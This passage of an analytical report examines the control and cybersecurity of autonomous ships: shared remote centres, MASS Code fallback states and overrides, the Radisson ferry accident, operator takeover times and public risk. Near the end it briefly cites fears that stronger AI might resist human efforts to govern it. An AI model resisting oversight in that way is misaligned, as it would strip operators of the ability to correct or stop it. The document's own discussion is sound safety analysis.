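The navigation awareness system and the ballast system ranked highest. The navigation awareness system combines sensor data into a picture of the ship's surroundings. Ballast gets less attention than navigation, but pumping water between tanks changes a ship's stability, so a break-in to the ballast system could be dangerous even if the ship stays on course.

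Other parts of the ranking are less convincing. Radar counts as high-risk only because it has more than 600 low risks, so a threshold of 605 would have excluded it. The route planner is rated medium and the anchoring system low, although their main components have almost the same scores. GNSS scores far lower than in Tam and Jones's study, partly because iTrust also counts GNSS spoofing as an attack on the awareness system.

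iTrust also left the shore centre out of the scoring and simply assumed that it was high-risk. That is reasonable, since the centre can give the ship orders, but it means the study cannot compare the centre with any other target. Neither study measured how often attacks happen. Their rankings are useful for deciding what to inspect first, but they are not estimates of the chance that somebody will hijack a ship.

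### One centre, several ships

Suppose ten ships each have their own remote operations centre, and intruders have a 1% chance of breaking into any given centre in a year. Now suppose a single centre, with the same 1% chance of a break-in, controls all ten ships.

| | Ten separate centres | One shared centre |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one break-in a year | 9.6% | 1% |
| Average number of ships exposed a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
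| Chance that all ten ships are exposed in the same year | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1% |

The average is the same, and the shared centre has fewer break-ins. But a break-in there exposes all ten ships at once, and harbours, tugs and rescue services may be unable to help that many. Ten separate centres that use the same software would not be fully independent, so the chance of them failing together would be much higher than in the table. A company can afford better protection for one centre than for ten, but the shared centre is a more rewarding target, so its chance of a break-in may not stay at 1%.

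Under SINTEF's plan for busy periods, a second shore crew takes over some of the ships. This would help after a break-in only if the intruder had not also reached the second crew's computers.

The IMO's MASS Code partly accounts for the problem. If a company adds a second ship to a centre approved for one, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind that approval. Each ship should have its own document setting out the minimum staff, and a centre with several ships should have an approved plan for sharing watches and other work among them. The system should treat anything abnormal that affects more than one ship as an alarm.

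Chapter 12 of the Code covers a compromised centre. Each ship's security plan should provide for the following steps:

1. Somebody or something detects the breach early.
2. A separate mechanism safely cuts off the centre's communications and control.
3. The ship enters a fallback state, a predefined safer condition, until it has a secure link to a secure centre. Alternatively, people take control from another location, which may be on the ship itself.
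4. The ship reconnects to the original centre only after someone has confirmed that the centre is secure.

The second step is the hardest to design. If only staff at the compromised centre can trigger the cut-off, the intruder may lock them out first. If the ship's software can trigger it, a false alarm, possibly one caused by an attacker, could cut off an uncompromised centre. A separate team with its own communications could make the decision, but it would need to be available at all hours.

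If nobody is aboard, cutting off the centre turns a local loss of control into a general one until another centre takes over. This may well be safer, but only if the fallback state suits the ship's location.

The Code allows only one location to control a ship at a time. If an intruder holds that location, this rule could shut out a second control centre trying to regain control. The second centre therefore needs a way, set up in advance, to take control without the first centre's consent. The Code also calls for orders to come from authenticated sources, but this is little help if the intruder is using an operator's account, because the intruder's orders will also be authenticated.

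### Cyber rules for ships

The MASS Code refers to two sets of requirements from the International Association of Classification Societies. UR E26 covers the cyber resilience of the whole ship, including dividing its networks into zones, detecting incidents, and isolating and restoring affected systems. UR E27 covers individual systems and equipment, so manufacturers do much of the work. Both apply to ships contracted for construction on or after 1 July 2024. Ships often sail for 25 years or more, so the requirements don't apply to much of the existing fleet, and they may not apply to an older ship refitted for autonomous operation. They also cover equipment on board, so the shore centre falls under the MASS Code and national rules instead.

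The US Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) took effect in July 2025. It requires operators to report cyber incidents, train staff, appoint a cybersecurity officer and write a cybersecurity plan. As published, it gave them until July 2027 to submit the plan. The rule covers US-flagged ships, port facilities and some offshore installations. It did not apply to the two ships that the Coast Guard boarded in August 2026 because they flew foreign flags.

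## Regaining control: fallback states, overrides and human takeover

When an autonomous ship loses its communications link, its position fix or a sensor, its software has to move it into a safer condition or a person has to take over. Under the IMO's MASS Code, designers should provide for both options and work out the details before the ship sails.

### From normal operation to contingency plan

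The Code distinguishes the limits of each system from those of the ship. A camera or a route planner has an operational design domain, the conditions in which it can work as intended, and should be able to detect when it is outside that domain. The ship has an operational envelope, the conditions in which it can operate safely. These include its sailing area, the traffic and weather there, the coverage of its link to shore, and the division of work between people and software.

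The envelope should allow for all "reasonably foreseeable" degraded states, so a ship can lose some equipment and stay inside the envelope. The table follows an invented ship whose envelope lets it operate with one working radar in clear weather but requires two in fog.

| Stage | Meaning in the Code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | The ship is within its envelope | Both radars work, and the ship makes 15 knots |
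| Degraded state | A system has left its own limits, but the ship is still within its envelope | One radar fails in clear weather |
| Departure from the envelope | The ship no longer meets the conditions for safe operation | Fog closes in |
| Fallback state | The ship enters a predefined safer condition | The ship slows to 5 knots and calls an operator |
| Contingency plan | The ship has gone beyond what its fallback states cover | The second radar fails, and operators call the coastguard and a tug |

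From the time the fog closes in until the ship has slowed down, the ship is outside its envelope but not yet in a fallback state. The Code calls this an unsafe state. A large ship may need several minutes to slow down, so software that detects falling visibility and acts early is a real advantage.

Designers should define and test how the ship enters a fallback state, stays in it safely and recovers from it. They should show that the fallback state prevents the situation from getting worse. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time.

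The Code uses the term "fallback state" inconsistently. Paragraph 9.6.2 applies it to a system that keeps working at reduced performance, which paragraph 8.3.3 would call a degraded state if the ship were still within its envelope. Entering a fallback state should set off an alert, so if the loss of one radar counted as a fallback, operators would get that alert on a clear day when the ship could safely carry on. The most sensible reading is that 9.6.2 concerns individual systems and chapter 8 concerns the whole ship, but the distinction between "degraded" and "fallback" would be easier to apply if the binding version of the Code used one definition throughout.

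### What each fallback needs

The Code leaves the choice of fallback to designers. The usual candidates depend on different equipment.

| Fallback | What has to work | Where it is a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Engine control and steering | In strong wind or current, or just ahead of faster ships |
| Hold position | Propulsion, electrical power, a compass and a source of position | In a busy lane, or when energy is running low |
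| Anchor | The anchor release, and a suitable depth and seabed | In deep water, in a traffic lane or above cables |
| Follow a safe route | Propulsion, steering, position, charts and collision avoidance | When the position or the chart may be wrong |
| Hand over to a person | An alert, a link or a crew aboard, and enough time | When the link is down or several ships need help at once |

Slowing down needs the least equipment, but below a certain speed the rudder has little effect, as the Dali's crew discovered, and the ship drifts with the wind and current. An ordinary cargo ship with one propeller and one rudder cannot push itself sideways in open water, so it usually cannot hold its position. The harbour ferry GreenHopper has two thrusters that can turn, so it can hold position much more easily. Dittmann and Blanke gave its control system a separate fail-safe mode in addition to automatic,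 joystick and manual control.

Under the Code, the anchor should work remotely or automatically during a fallback state, and the machinery should keep running when the link fails. A ship also needs a way to deploy its emergency towing gear without a crew if nobody could otherwise do it quickly, so that a tug has something to attach to.

When a ship stops, other ships also have to steer around it. COLREG requires most vessels to keep clear of a ship that is "not under command", meaning that exceptional circumstances prevent it from manoeuvring as the rules require. A ship that has stopped only because it lost its link may still be able to manoeuvre, so it might not qualify. Under the Code, autonomous ships have no privilege over conventional ones.

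### A lost link and a false position

The choice becomes much harder when two things go wrong together. In an invented case, a cargo ship with nobody aboard is heading north at 15 knots in a busy lane 2 nautical miles wide. A spoofer has slowly shifted its reported position 1 mile to the west, and the autopilot has steered it 1 mile to the east in response. When the link to shore then fails, the ship's display shows it in the middle of the lane, but it is really at the eastern edge.

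The ship's fallback route to a waiting area passes 0.8 miles west of a shoal. If the software follows that route using the false position, the ship will actually travel 1 mile east of the route and run 0.2 miles into the shoal.

| Fallback | If the software trusts the false position | If the software has rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 5 knots | Still works, and each mile takes 12 minutes instead of 4 | Still works |
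| Hold position | The ship moves whenever the spoofer changes the error, and blocks the lane | The ship needs another source of position, or it will drift |
| Anchor | The chart may show a clear seabed where there is really a cable | An echo sounder can measure the depth but cannot rule out cables |
| Follow the safe route | The ship runs onto the shoal | The ship cannot follow the route until it finds its position another way |
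| Hand over to the shore centre | Impossible without a link | Impossible without a link |

A ship holding position only has to keep its reported position constant, so it can remain still if the position error stays at exactly 1 mile. If the error grows by another mile in an hour, the ship will move a mile in the opposite direction while its display shows it standing still.

The least bad first response is probably to slow down to a speed at which the rudder still works, steer along the lane by compass, avoid other ships using radar and cameras, and warn them by radio that the ship's position is unreliable. None of this needs GNSS or the link. Once the ship has matched the coastline on radar to the chart, it can go to the waiting area.

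The ship cannot continue like this for long, because it started at the edge of the lane and a cross-current could soon carry it out. The software also cannot simply return to the last good position, because it may be unable to identify which one that was.

The most dangerous design responds only to the lost link. The software may then select a safe route to follow, because nothing has flagged the ship's position as unreliable. A better design would first check the position against radar and, if radar could not confirm it, rule out every fallback that depends on GNSS.

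Under the Code, protective measures should take account of foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, and should consist mainly of independent layers. Two fallback states that both rely on GNSS provide only one layer of protection against spoofing. The communications link may not be independent either, since some satellite terminals use GNSS to point their antennas.

Until the link returns, this is a general loss of control in Scherer's sense. Staff at a traffic centre with its own shore radar might see where the ship really was, but they could only warn everyone else unless they had both the authority and a secure channel to steer it.

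### Overrides, alerts and connectivity

In the Code, overriding a system means taking control of what it does, so a button that only stopped the engine would not be enough, because somebody would still have to steer. The override for a navigation system should be simple to operate, independent of that system, and able to give a person control immediately.

Earlier accidents show that a ship can meet one of these demands and miss another. The toggle switches on the Matthew Flinders III were independent of the faulty sensor but not simple to use. The Yorktown had 15 control positions, but they all depended on one network.

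Independence is harder to achieve from shore because a remote order has to cross a radio link and pass through equipment on the ship before it reaches the rudder. Designers can add a second radio and a small separate computer connected directly to the steering gear, but normal and emergency orders still move the same rudder.

A simple override is also easier to trigger by mistake. In June 2025, one mistaken message released the lock on the Navy's uncrewed boat. Asking an operator to confirm an override would take a second or two, which is usually an acceptable delay. A long series of menus and passwords might keep out more intruders, but could also delay the operator when the ship is in trouble.

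Alerts have to reach someone who can act on them. The Code's chapter on alerts calls for no more than one alert per situation, if practicable, and for enough information to understand the consequences. An audible alert should lead the operator to the screen for the relevant function. The master should have access to alerts at all times.

A ship should raise an alert when it enters a fallback state, when it needs to enter one but cannot, and when it loses a backup. It should also raise an alert when an essential system is about to leave its design domain, to give the operator some warning before the failure.

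An alert sent over a dead link will never arrive, so the shore centre has to treat silence as a warning. The ship and the centre commonly exchange short messages at regular intervals. If the ship receives nothing for, say, 10 seconds, it starts its fallback response, and if the centre receives nothing, it sounds an alarm. At 15 knots the ship moves 77 metres in those 10 seconds. A shorter limit would reveal failures sooner, but harmless interruptions would also trigger these responses.

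Each end needs its own timer because a link can fail in one direction. If the ship can transmit but not receive, the operators will still see live pictures and may think they are in control, even though the ship has already begun to slow down. The ship should signal that it has entered a fallback state, and the operators' screens should show whether the ship is receiving their orders.

The Code's connectivity chapter calls for the link to keep its full capacity after any single failure. If capacity falls anyway, the most important data should go first, for example steering orders before engine-room video. The chapter sets no minimum data rate or maximum delay, because these depend on the ship and the phase of its voyage.

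It can also be read in more than one way. The safer reading is that a satellite network counts as part of "the system", so an outage of the whole network is also a single failure and the ship needs a second network.

### The Radisson

Control can also fail to pass between two people, or between two places on the same bridge. On 18 October 2024 the conventional passenger ferry Radisson, carrying 94 passengers and nine crew, hit a wharf in Québec at 6.3 knots, injuring four passengers and one crew member. The Maritime Executive's *Failed Control Transfer Caused Ferry to Hit Dock, Injuring Two*, published in September 2026, summarises the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's (TSB) findings, though its headline gives the wrong number of injuries.

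The ferry had three control stations on its bridge. Until 2022, chains connected their levers, so moving one moved the others. The owner, Société des traversiers du Québec (STQ), then replaced the engine and installed electronic controls without this connection. To transfer command from one station to another, an officer first had to set the lever at the second station to roughly the same position as the lever at the first.

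About a minute into the crossing from Lévis, the master began transferring control from the right-hand station to the left-hand one and walked across the bridge. About three minutes later he tried to slow down, but the engine did not respond. The ferry was travelling at about 10 knots and was roughly 250 metres, or 49 seconds, from the corner of the wharf. The bridge team tried the other two stations without success. The steering still worked, and the master turned left to avoid a moored vessel before the ferry struck the corner.

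The TSB found that the indicator lights were small and hard to see in sunlight, and that the crew had no audible signal of whether a transfer had succeeded. STQ's written procedure lacked the detail needed to complete or check a transfer. In its risk assessment, the company had rated hitting a wharf as a high risk and proposed training as the remedy, but investigators found no record of training on the new controls.

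Transfers had already failed on the Radisson in spring 2024, and in one case the ferry hit a dock. Crews had asked for clearer instructions and a third person on the bridge, but STQ had made neither change by October.

The ferry first reported a total failure of the engine's bridge control system, according to the TSB's *Marine transportation safety investigation M24C0256*. The crew may therefore not yet have known that the problem lay in the transfer. A week after the accident, Société des traversiers du Québec announced in *Retour du service à deux navires le 26 octobre* (2024) that a series of factors had prevented the transfer and that it had added audible signals.

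Other ships have had similar accidents. In June 2022 the trawler Kirkella hit a moored tug in Hull after the trawler's control levers did not match during a transfer from the bridge to the engine room, according to The Maritime Executive's *Control Transfer Error Sent a Trawler Into the Side of a Tug* (2024). Marine Link described a US ferry that also had three bridge stations. When its captain tried to transfer propulsion control while docking, the transfer failed and the crew could not slow the ferry enough from 12 knots.

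Under the MASS Code, both the ship and the shore centre should clearly indicate who has control, and a transfer should not cause any loss of control. One way to achieve this is for the old station to keep control until the new one has made the engine or rudder respond. On the Radisson, a small movement of the left-hand lever straight after the transfer might have exposed the problem about three minutes before the master needed to slow down.

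### How long people need

A person who takes control also has to understand what is happening. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 master mariners how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation after a junior officer called them. The researchers used this as a stand-in for taking over from an autonomous ship, because the ship had been running without the master's involvement.

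The masters' average estimate was 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. Nine of them estimated five minutes for an emergency, during which a ship at 18 knots would travel 1.5 nautical miles. The longest emergency estimate was 10 minutes. More experienced masters did not report being any faster.

For their most stressful call, the masters recalled needing 3.1 minutes on average and having 8.1 available. That leaves an encouraging five minutes to act, but the average doesn't show the cases where a slow response coincides with an urgent problem. Masters most often named calls about avoiding a collision as the most stressful. Wróbel and colleagues suspected that officers had sometimes called too late.

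A small group of volunteers supplied these figures from memory. The figures also include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a desk would not have to make. Wróbel and colleagues cite studies of automated vehicles that suggest about 20 seconds or more for somebody already at the controls.

A remote operator taking over from software may be at a disadvantage because there is no junior officer to ask what happened. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters found the junior officer's briefing effective, but only 18 found the bridge alarms and messages effective. Eleven found the alarms ineffective, while only one found the briefing ineffective.

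*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* describes a more direct test, in which 32 gamers and navigators supervised simulated vessels and intervened twice. The first time, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control. The second time, the participants had to notice the event themselves and take over.

The experiment varied the participants' background (gamers or navigators), the number of vessels (one or three), the time they spent monitoring beforehand (5 or 30 minutes), the time they had to respond (20 or 60 seconds), and whether they had a decision-support system. Participants performed worse with three vessels, with less time to respond, and without decision support. Neither gamers nor navigators performed better overall. Longer monitoring affected boredom but made little difference to performance.

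The five factors make 32 possible combinations, and there were only 32 participants, so the results are better evidence about each factor separately than about how the factors work together. Every participant did the handover first, which gave them some practice before the takeover. Half an hour is also much shorter than a conventional watch, which often lasts four hours, and boredom might matter more by the end of a full watch.

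The table converts the times into distances for a ship at 15 knots, which covers about 460 metres a minute.

| Time before anyone acts | What the figure represents | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | The shorter limit in the experiment | 150 metres |
| 60 seconds | The longer limit in the experiment | 460 metres |
| 2.9 minutes | Masters' average estimate for an emergency | 1.3 kilometres |
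| 6.1 minutes | Masters' average estimate for a routine call | 2.8 kilometres |
| 10 minutes | Masters' longest estimate for an emergency | 4.6 kilometres |

A slow takeover can therefore still succeed in mid-ocean, but when the Dali first lost power, it was less than 1.3 kilometres from the bridge it later hit.

How early the software alerts the operator can matter more than how fast the operator responds. For example, two ships 4 nautical miles apart and approaching head-on at 15 knots each will meet in eight minutes. In this example, the operator needs three minutes to understand the situation, and the ship needs two minutes to turn far enough.

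| | Software asks at once | Software tries alone for three minutes first |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the ships meet | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Software works on the problem alone | 0 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Operator grasps the situation | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Ship turns | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Time to spare | 3 minutes | 0 minutes |

Designers cannot solve this by having the software call for help whenever another ship appears. Most encounters are harmless, and an operator who gets 50 unnecessary calls a day may be slower to answer the next one.

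### When computers outpace people

Scherer's concern that a computer may act before a person can respond applies more to a ship's machinery than to its steering. The Dali's crew had six seconds to cancel the engine shutdown. A faster display would hardly have helped, so the system's designers in effect decided whether the engine would shut down.

Although ships turn slowly, navigation software can change its plan faster than the person supervising it can follow. If it calculates a new route every second, it will produce about 170 in the 2.9 minutes that the average master needs to understand the situation. By the time the operator works out why the ship was turning right, the software may have switched to slowing down instead.

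Software could show its intended manoeuvre and keep to it unless something important changes. This would make the ship's movements easier for its operator and nearby ships to predict. But the software must determine which changes are important, and if it waits too long to revise its plan, it loses some of the benefit of reacting quickly.

*Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* proposes two other aids. One is a display that appears automatically with an alarm and gives the operator just enough information to catch up. The other is a copy of the ship's decision software that runs in the shore centre, so the operator can follow what the ship is probably doing while the link is briefly down.

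Such a copy would be useful for a few seconds or minutes in quiet water. It would become less reliable as soon as the ship detected something missing from the copy, such as a fishing boat coming out of the fog. It would also share any false GNSS position.

### One operator, several ships

Companies want one shore team to supervise several ships, because a separate operator for each would save little labour. It is unclear how many ships one person can safely watch, and *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a student thesis, noted a lack of research on this. Its study split 13 participants into groups that monitored one, three or six vessels, so each group had only about four people.

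Trials with real vessels have been small as well. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) reports a live trial in which five participants took control of an experimental vessel in a sheltered harbour. They played a captain responsible for ten ferries, who had to monitor any ferry where something unusual happened and move to a remote driving station if necessary. The trial used interviews to study their awareness, workload and trust. A trial this small, in one harbour, cannot show whether a captain could look after ten ferries every day.

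Some arithmetic shows why the number matters. Let each of n ships need help r times an hour at random, and let each case occupy the operator for m hours. While the operator is busy with one ship, another will need help at an average rate of about

n × (n − 1) × r² × m

times an hour. If each ship needs help once in 100 hours and each case takes 15 minutes, r is 0.01 and m is 0.25.

| Ships per operator | Average time between overlapping calls |
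|---|---|
| 1 | No overlaps |
| 3 | About nine months |
| 6 | About eight weeks |
| 10 | About 19 days |

Going from three ships to ten a little more than triples the number of ships but makes overlaps 15 times as common. The rates are invented, but the pattern holds whenever calls are fairly rare.

The formula assumes that the ships get into trouble independently. A satellite outage, regional spoofing or a faulty update can affect all ten at once. If the operator then needs three minutes to understand each ship's situation, the last ship will wait 27 minutes for attention. At 15 knots it will have travelled almost 7 nautical miles. A second shore crew can shorten the wait, as SINTEF has proposed, but the ships still need fallback states that keep them safe until someone is available.

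The Code calls for screens that sort alerts by ship and let an operator hand selected ships to another station. Handing ships over helps only if someone is at the other station, and it involves another transfer of control, with the risks the Radisson's crew encountered.

### Keeping operators in practice

Better automation would reduce the number of emergencies, but operators who rarely need to take over may become worse at it. Porathe writes in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* that one operator will probably oversee several ships on long ocean passages and may lose both skills and "ship sense".

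The Code addresses this in general terms. Watch duties should help people stay attentive, and drills should include remote operators. Where a ship has both a crew and a shore centre, they should practise emergencies and system failures together.

The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* recommends that operators prove their competence in tests instead of just completing a course. It also recommends simulator practice with degraded sensors, delayed communications, several vessels and emergency handovers. These are sensible choices because the conditions that trigger a request for human help often make takeover harder too. An operator who has trained only with clear images may be unprepared for a salt-covered camera and a two-second communications delay.

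Exercises can also test what happens when remote takeover is impossible. Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, studied a sequence of emergencies on an uncrewed river ferry: a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and a lost link to shore. Professional rescuers took part alongside people playing the passengers and the remote operator. If the link is lost, passengers may have to follow instructions from the ship itself or wait for rescuers.

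Michael Kei, a vice president of the classification society ABS, thinks the industry has paid too little attention to how people supervise autonomous systems and intervene in them. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026) also warned that training has not kept pace with the technology. ABS certifies ships, so it has an interest in more testing, but the small number of participants in the takeover studies supports Kei's view. A shipping company could collect better evidence by disconnecting operators from the automation without warning in a simulator and timing how long they take to give the first correct order.

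## Whether these failures endanger the public more than human error does

Human crews also run ships into bridges and other vessels. Reading Scherer's claim closely helps in judging whether losing control of autonomous ships endangers the public more, because its wording is narrower than it first appears.

### What Scherer claimed

Scherer wrote, without giving figures, that problems of control make AI a potential source of public risk "on a scale that far exceeds the more familiar forms of public risk", meaning those that come solely from human behaviour.

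Peter Huber coined the term "public risk" in a 1985 article in the Columbia Law Review. He used it for threats to health or safety that are produced centrally or in large numbers, widely spread, and "largely outside the individual risk bearer's direct understanding and control". Early writers on the subject mostly discussed nuclear technology, environmental threats and mass-produced goods.

An officer who falls asleep on watch fits Huber's definition of a public risk badly. People in nearby boats cannot control what the officer does, but nobody mass-produced the mistake. A navigation program that one company installs on 200 ships fits much better. Automation therefore makes accidents at sea more like public risks, even if it also makes them rarer. However, this changes the kind of risk, and Scherer's claim is about its size.

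Failures of autonomous ships endanger the public more than human error does only if at least some of the following are true: the failures strike many ships together in a way that crews' mistakes do not; accidents turn out worse because nobody is aboard to limit the damage; software that learns is hard to bring back under control; and the people in danger have less say than they have now.

People have little say in how nearby ships are run, whether autonomous or conventional, so their lack of control does little to show that autonomous ships' failures endanger the public more than human error does. The road workers on the Baltimore bridge had no say in how the crew of the Dali, a conventional ship, supplied fuel to its generators. A skipper can at least radio the officer on an approaching conventional ship to ask what it will do next, but the difference is small if a remote operator answers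 the radio for an autonomous ship.

### One flaw on 200 ships

Suppose a company has 200 ships with ordinary crews, and each ship independently has a one in 1,000 chance per day of a serious crew error. A second company has 200 autonomous ships that all run the same program, and each day there is a one in 1,000 chance that a flaw in the program disables all of them. Both fleets average 0.2 failures a day, or 73 a year, but the second company's failures happen 200 at a time, on average once every 1,000 days.

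| | Independent crew errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Days with at least one failure | About 66 a year | One every 2.7 years |
| Days with two or more ships in trouble | About 6 a year | One every 2.7 years |
| Days with four or more ships in trouble | One every 50 years | One every 2.7 years |
| Days with all 200 ships in trouble | Practically never | One every 2.7 years |

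The variance of the daily number of failures shows the same thing. For n ships with a daily failure chance of p, it is

np(1 − p) if the failures are independent, and

n²p(1 − p) if they all have the same cause.

The second is n times the first, so with 200 ships the variance is 200 times as large, although the average is the same.

There may not be enough help for every ship, as after a break-in at a shared operations centre. If all the ships sail along one coast with three tugs, and each failure occupies a tug for a day, some ship in the first fleet goes without help about once every 48 years. In the second fleet, 197 ships go without help every 2.7 years. The total harm can therefore be much greater in the second fleet, even though both fleets have the same average number of failures.

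If a common flaw caused 5% of each autonomous ship's failures, all 200 ships would fail together about once in 55 years. That rate might be tolerable for small delivery robots but is harder to accept for tankers.

The example also overstates the danger of software flaws, because many of them need a trigger that different ships meet at different times. If a program mishandles a crossing with two other ships, it may fail on one ship in March and on another in June, and the company can correct it after the first accident. A company has no equally direct way to stop 200 officers from repeating a mistake that one of them makes. The dangerous flaws are those with a trigger that reaches every ship at once, such as a date the program cannot process.

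Crews' mistakes are not completely independent either, since officers in one company follow the same procedures and may share bad habits. Conventional ships also share equipment and signals. The spoofing around the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 affected thousands of vessels within two weeks, and most of them had crews who could fall back on radar and their own eyes.

Shared failure is still the best argument for Scherer's claim, because it is the only kind of event that a fleet run by software can produce but crews almost never could. Companies can reduce the risk by installing updates on a few ships first, or by using different navigation programs in different parts of the fleet. Both measures cost money, and the second requires engineers to test and maintain more than one program.

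### How much harm one ship can do

A ship of 100,000 tonnes moving at 8 knots, or 4.12 metres a second, has a kinetic energy of

½ × 100,000,000 kg × (4.12 m/s)² ≈ 850 million joules.

This is about the energy of 68 forty-tonne lorries at 90 kilometres an hour. Burning about 24 litres of diesel releases as much, but a ship can transfer much of it to a bridge pier within seconds. At 16 knots the ship would have four times as much energy.

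A ship of a given mass and speed collides with the same energy whether an officer or a program is steering, so a single autonomous ship is unlikely to cause a far larger collision than a conventional ship of the same size. The cargo may matter more than the force of the impact, because oil or chemicals can harm people and wildlife long after the ship has stopped, but that harm doesn't depend on who was steering either.

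At the same speed, the five-ton Mayflower would have had about 1/20,000 of the large ship's energy. The greatest risk to people ashore would come from large crewless cargo ships sailing through ports and past bridges, but none is yet in regular service. To keep crewless ships from becoming a public risk on Scherer's scale, designers could start by limiting their size, speed and cargo near land.

### Software that learns

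Scherer thought control might be hard to regain if a machine's designers had allowed it to learn and adapt. He argued that designers have a commercial reason to want software that finds solutions they did not think of, so some unexpected behaviour is part of what they are selling.

This applies poorly to a neural network that engineers train ashore and that learns nothing at sea. If it behaves badly, they can reinstall an earlier version. But if a program kept adjusting itself during voyages, its behaviour would drift from what testers had approved, and after an accident engineers would have to work out which experience had changed it. The MASS Code's rule on new surveys after major software updates would also be hard to apply to a program that changed every day.

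Learning would also affect how failures spread across a fleet. If each ship learned only from its own voyages, their programs would gradually diverge and share fewer new flaws. Pooling what the ships learned would spread both useful and harmful lessons to the whole fleet.

Whether people can take back control depends more on the override than on the program's learning. A switch that disconnects the navigation program from the rudder works whatever the program has learned, as long as someone can reach it and then steer the ship. Scherer also reported fears that stronger forms of AI might resist all human efforts to govern them. A collision-avoidance program that can only choose courses and speeds has no obvious way to resist. A general-purpose AI agent with access to the ship's networks might have one, but none of the commercial ships described here is known to be steered by such an agent.

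### What "80% human error" means

The usual case for autonomous ships is that human error causes about 80% of accidents at sea, so removing the humans should prevent most of them. The figure has circulated since at least 1976, when a British research board used it. In *Searching for the origins of the myth*, Wróbel (2021) looked for the figure's source and found the support for it unconvincing.

De Vos, Hekkenberg and Valdez Banda (2021) had similar doubts in *The Impact of Autonomous Ships on Safety at Sea*. They wrote that published figures for the share of accidents caused by human error range from about 60% to 90%, but few of the publications that give them rest on original research. Two recent papers, for example, cite a conference paper from 2000, which cites studies from the early 1990s. The better-supported figures are at the low end. The European Maritime Safety Agency found that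 a human action was the main contributing cause in 65% of the accidents it recorded, and a separate analysis of accident reports suggested at least 60%.

Even an accurate percentage would not show how many accidents automation can prevent, because accident reports leave out most of the accidents that crews prevent. De Vos and colleagues point out that when a crew repairs a failing system in time, usually nobody reports it. When the crew fails to repair it, investigators may record the accident as human error.

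In a hypothetical fleet with 100 accidents a year, 60 begin with a crew's mistake, 20 with an equipment fault that the crew should have fixed, and 20 with a fault that nobody could have fixed. Investigators would blame human error for 80 of them. The crews also fix 200 other faults a year that would have caused accidents, and these appear in no statistics.

If the company removes the crews, the 60 accidents that began with their mistakes disappear and 40 remain. Each of the 200 other faults that the software and the staff ashore fail to handle adds another accident. The total falls to 60 if they handle 90% of those faults, stays at 100 if they handle 70%, and rises to 140 if they handle only half.

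That calculation assumes that neither the software nor anyone ashore makes mistakes. Remote operators, programmers and maintenance workers do make them, so some human error will move from the crew to these workers. The 80% figure is consistent with either a large improvement in safety or none, depending on how many faults crews quietly fix, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of that number.

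### A hundred accidents without a crew

Studying how real accidents would have unfolded without a crew can help answer this question. Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017) did this in *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation*, using 100 accident reports covering 119 vessels. The accidents killed 63 people in total, and most happened between 1999 and 2015.

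They first sorted the causes of each accident into 21 categories, such as poor supervision and hardware faults, and judged whether each category would matter more or less on an unmanned ship. They used these judgments to decide whether the accident would have been more or less likely. They then assumed it had happened anyway and asked whether the consequences would have been better or worse with nobody aboard.

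| Type of accident | Reports | Less likely without a crew | More likely | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 33 | 24 | 2 | 7 |
| Collision | 19 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Fire or explosion | 24 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Flooding | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Loss of stability, structure or buoyancy | 11 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Damage to cargo | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 47 | 16 | 37 |

The benefit of autonomy is almost entirely in navigation. Many of the groundings happened because an officer was distracted or following a bad passage plan, and a computer should be able to avoid both. Fires often started in the cargo, which would be just as likely to catch fire on an unmanned ship. Other fires came from poor maintenance, which could become a bigger problem with no engineer aboard.

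The sample underrepresented navigation accidents. Groundings and collisions made up 52% of the reports but 73% of accidents worldwide from 2011 to 2013. If the results for navigation accidents and all others are weighted by their worldwide shares, about 60% of accidents become less likely on autonomous ships and 12% more likely. On frequency alone, the study is quite favourable to autonomous ships.

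The consequences of accidents look worse without a crew. Wróbel and colleagues expected more damage to the ship and cargo in 16 of the 24 fires, and worse results in six of the nine floods. Eleven of the 19 collisions would have gone much the same way. In the other eight, the damage was so serious or complicated that a ship needed help from shore, or its crew had to abandon it and board another vessel. An unmanned ship might be unable to pick up people from a boat it had just hit.

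A crew can help contain a fire at sea, as happened on the container ship Charlotte Maersk. On 7 July 2010, three hours after the ship left Port Klang in Malaysia, smoke rose from its forward part. A chemical had probably exploded in the heat, although it had been stowed according to the rules of the time. The crew turned the ship out of the shipping lane, cooled the area around the fire with hoses and released carbon dioxide into the holds below. With help from other ships and a firefighting aircraft, they got the fire under control after 24 hours. They also had to open some containers to put out small fires inside.

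The ship lost about 160 containers, and one crew member had breathing problems from the smoke. Without a crew, nobody would have breathed the smoke, but the explosion would still have happened, and an automatic system that could do all this work would have been very hard to build. In five other fires, having no crew might have helped, because people had died or were missing at critical moments, which delayed the release of carbon dioxide.

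The results are best treated as a first estimate. Wróbel and colleagues assumed that the ship's control systems would handle most conditions properly and detect unexpected ones in ample time, which they admitted was "somewhat idealistic". That assumption probably makes the results on accident frequency too favourable. The results on severity may be too pessimistic, because the scoring rules made it easier to rate an accident's consequences as worse than as better. They rated only about 30% of their results as having low uncertainty.

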